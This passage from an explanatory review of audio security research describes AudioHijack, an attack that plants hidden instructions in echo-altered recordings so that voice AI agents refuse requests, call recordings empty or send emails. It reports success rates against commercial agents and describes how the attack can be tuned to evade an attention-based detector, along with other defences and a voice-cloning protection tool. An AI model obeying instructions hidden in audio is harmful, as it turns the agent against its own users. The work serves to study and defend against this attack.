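
The main experiment included 13,000 trials but only about 130 altered recordings, each tested with 100 requests. This is good evidence that an altered recording keeps working when the user's request changes, but weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could alter any given recording. The attack was also less effective on longer recordings. With 15 seconds altered, the success rate fell from 97% for a one-minute file to 58% for a ten-minute file, though altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute file raised its rate to 89%.

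Chen and colleagues call the attack imperceptible, but they tested this with software rather than listeners. For speech, the altered recordings scored 3.16 on a standard measure of sound quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5, compared with 2.23 for a more conventional attack. However, the software compared AudioHijack's recordings with versions that already had a natural echo, so the score measures how natural the echo was, not whether someone who knew the original would notice a difference. An echo might seem normal in a recorded meeting but odd in a familiar song.

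The attack also worked on three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI. Chen and colleagues used recordings that had already succeeded against openly available models from the same families. Against the two agents closely related to those models, the attack succeeded 52% to 98% of the time, depending on the goal. Against the third, which had a different and larger language model, it succeeded 14% to 65% of the time. These rates would probably be lower if the recordings had not been selected for earlier success. The researchers reported the problem to both companies.

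### Defences against AudioHijack

They adapted several defences to audio, mostly with disappointing results:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Warn the model about hidden instructions and give examples | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour |
| Ask the model whether its answer fits the user's request | Detected 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of normal recordings |
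| Hide some audio tokens and check how much the output probabilities change | Error rates of 21% to 36% when missed attacks and false alarms were equally common |
| Distort the recording slightly and make the same check | Little better than guessing |
| Check how the model divides its attention between the recording and the request | Detected 93% of attacks |

Asking the model to check its own answer worked poorly when the attack made it refuse a request or say the recording was empty, since such answers look harmless. It worked better when the answer was openly malicious.

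The attention check worked best because the attack depends on drawing attention to the recording. But when Chen and colleagues reduced this effect to avoid detection, the check caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

False alarms could also be a problem. Of the recordings that the check flagged, 98% were real attacks. If half of the test recordings were attacks, the check flagged about 2% of the normal ones. In a service where one recording in 1,000 is an attack, it would then raise about 20 false alarms for every attack it found. That might be acceptable if a flag only led to an extra question, but not if it blocked the user.

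Filtering out inaudible sound, as Dompteur does, should help little against AudioHijack, because the echo is not below the hearing threshold. A more promising approach is to limit what the model can do without permission. One model, Voxtral-Mini, often asked the user to confirm before sending an email, and the two-step attack succeeded only 59% of the time against it, compared with 83% and 95% against the other two. A developer could require this confirmation and enforce it outside the model, where the recording can't influence it.

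### Protecting a voice from cloning

People can also protect their voices by adding perturbations to their own recordings. Speech synthesis software can imitate a voice from a short sample, and criminals use these imitations for fraud. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that alters a recording before its owner posts it online, so that software trained on it produces a poor imitation.

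E2E-VGuard disrupts voice cloning by changing the features that synthesis software uses to represent a voice and by making a speech recogniser transcribe the recording wrongly. Cloning services often use a recogniser to produce the text for training, and if that text is wrong, the synthesiser learns to connect words with the wrong sounds. To make the changes less audible, the program uses the same masking loss as Qin and colleagues, along with a penalty on the overall size of the perturbation.

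Zhang and colleagues tested E2E-VGuard on 16 open synthesisers and three commercial services. They used a neural network to score how closely the cloned voices resembled the real ones, with 1 being a perfect match. The average score for the commercial services fell from 0.689 to 0.203. For six open systems that they trained on the recordings, the version of E2E-VGuard that moves the voice away from the original without aiming at another speaker lowered the scores from between 0.64 and 0.73 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

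The effect on pronunciation varied much more between synthesisers. With the same version, the share of wrong words rose from 4.5% to 83% for Dia-1.6B, but only from 3.5% to 4.5% for Index-TTS. A clone from Index-TTS would therefore speak clearly but sound like someone else.

Zhang and colleagues use "imperceptibility" to mean that the recording remains usable, even if it sounds different from the original. Their recordings scored 1.95 or 2.32, depending on the version, on the quality scale where AudioHijack scored 3.16. Removing both the masking loss and the size penalty lowered the 1.95 to 1.54, so together they improved the quality, but many listeners would probably still notice the noise. That may be acceptable for a casual video but not for a musician or an audiobook narrator.

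Audible noise may also explain why the protection is hard to remove. MP3 compression, which discards much of what people can't hear, raised the resemblance only from 0.113 to 0.125 for one synthesiser and from 0.074 to 0.154 for another. Noise-removal software left the resemblance at about 0.25, although it made the cloned speech considerably clearer. The protection also survived when the researchers played the recordings through a laptop and re-recorded them with phones about a metre away. Masked attacks on recognisers did much worse in real rooms, but they had to make the recogniser output one exact sentence, whereas E2E-VGuard only has to spoil the imitation.

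These tests used general-purpose tools. A more determined cloner could run E2E-VGuard on thousands of clean recordings and train a network to reverse the change, just as a bot's owner could generate training data for a sine-wave CAPTCHA. The person posting a recording has to choose the perturbation without knowing which synthesiser or cleaning software somebody will use on it years later.
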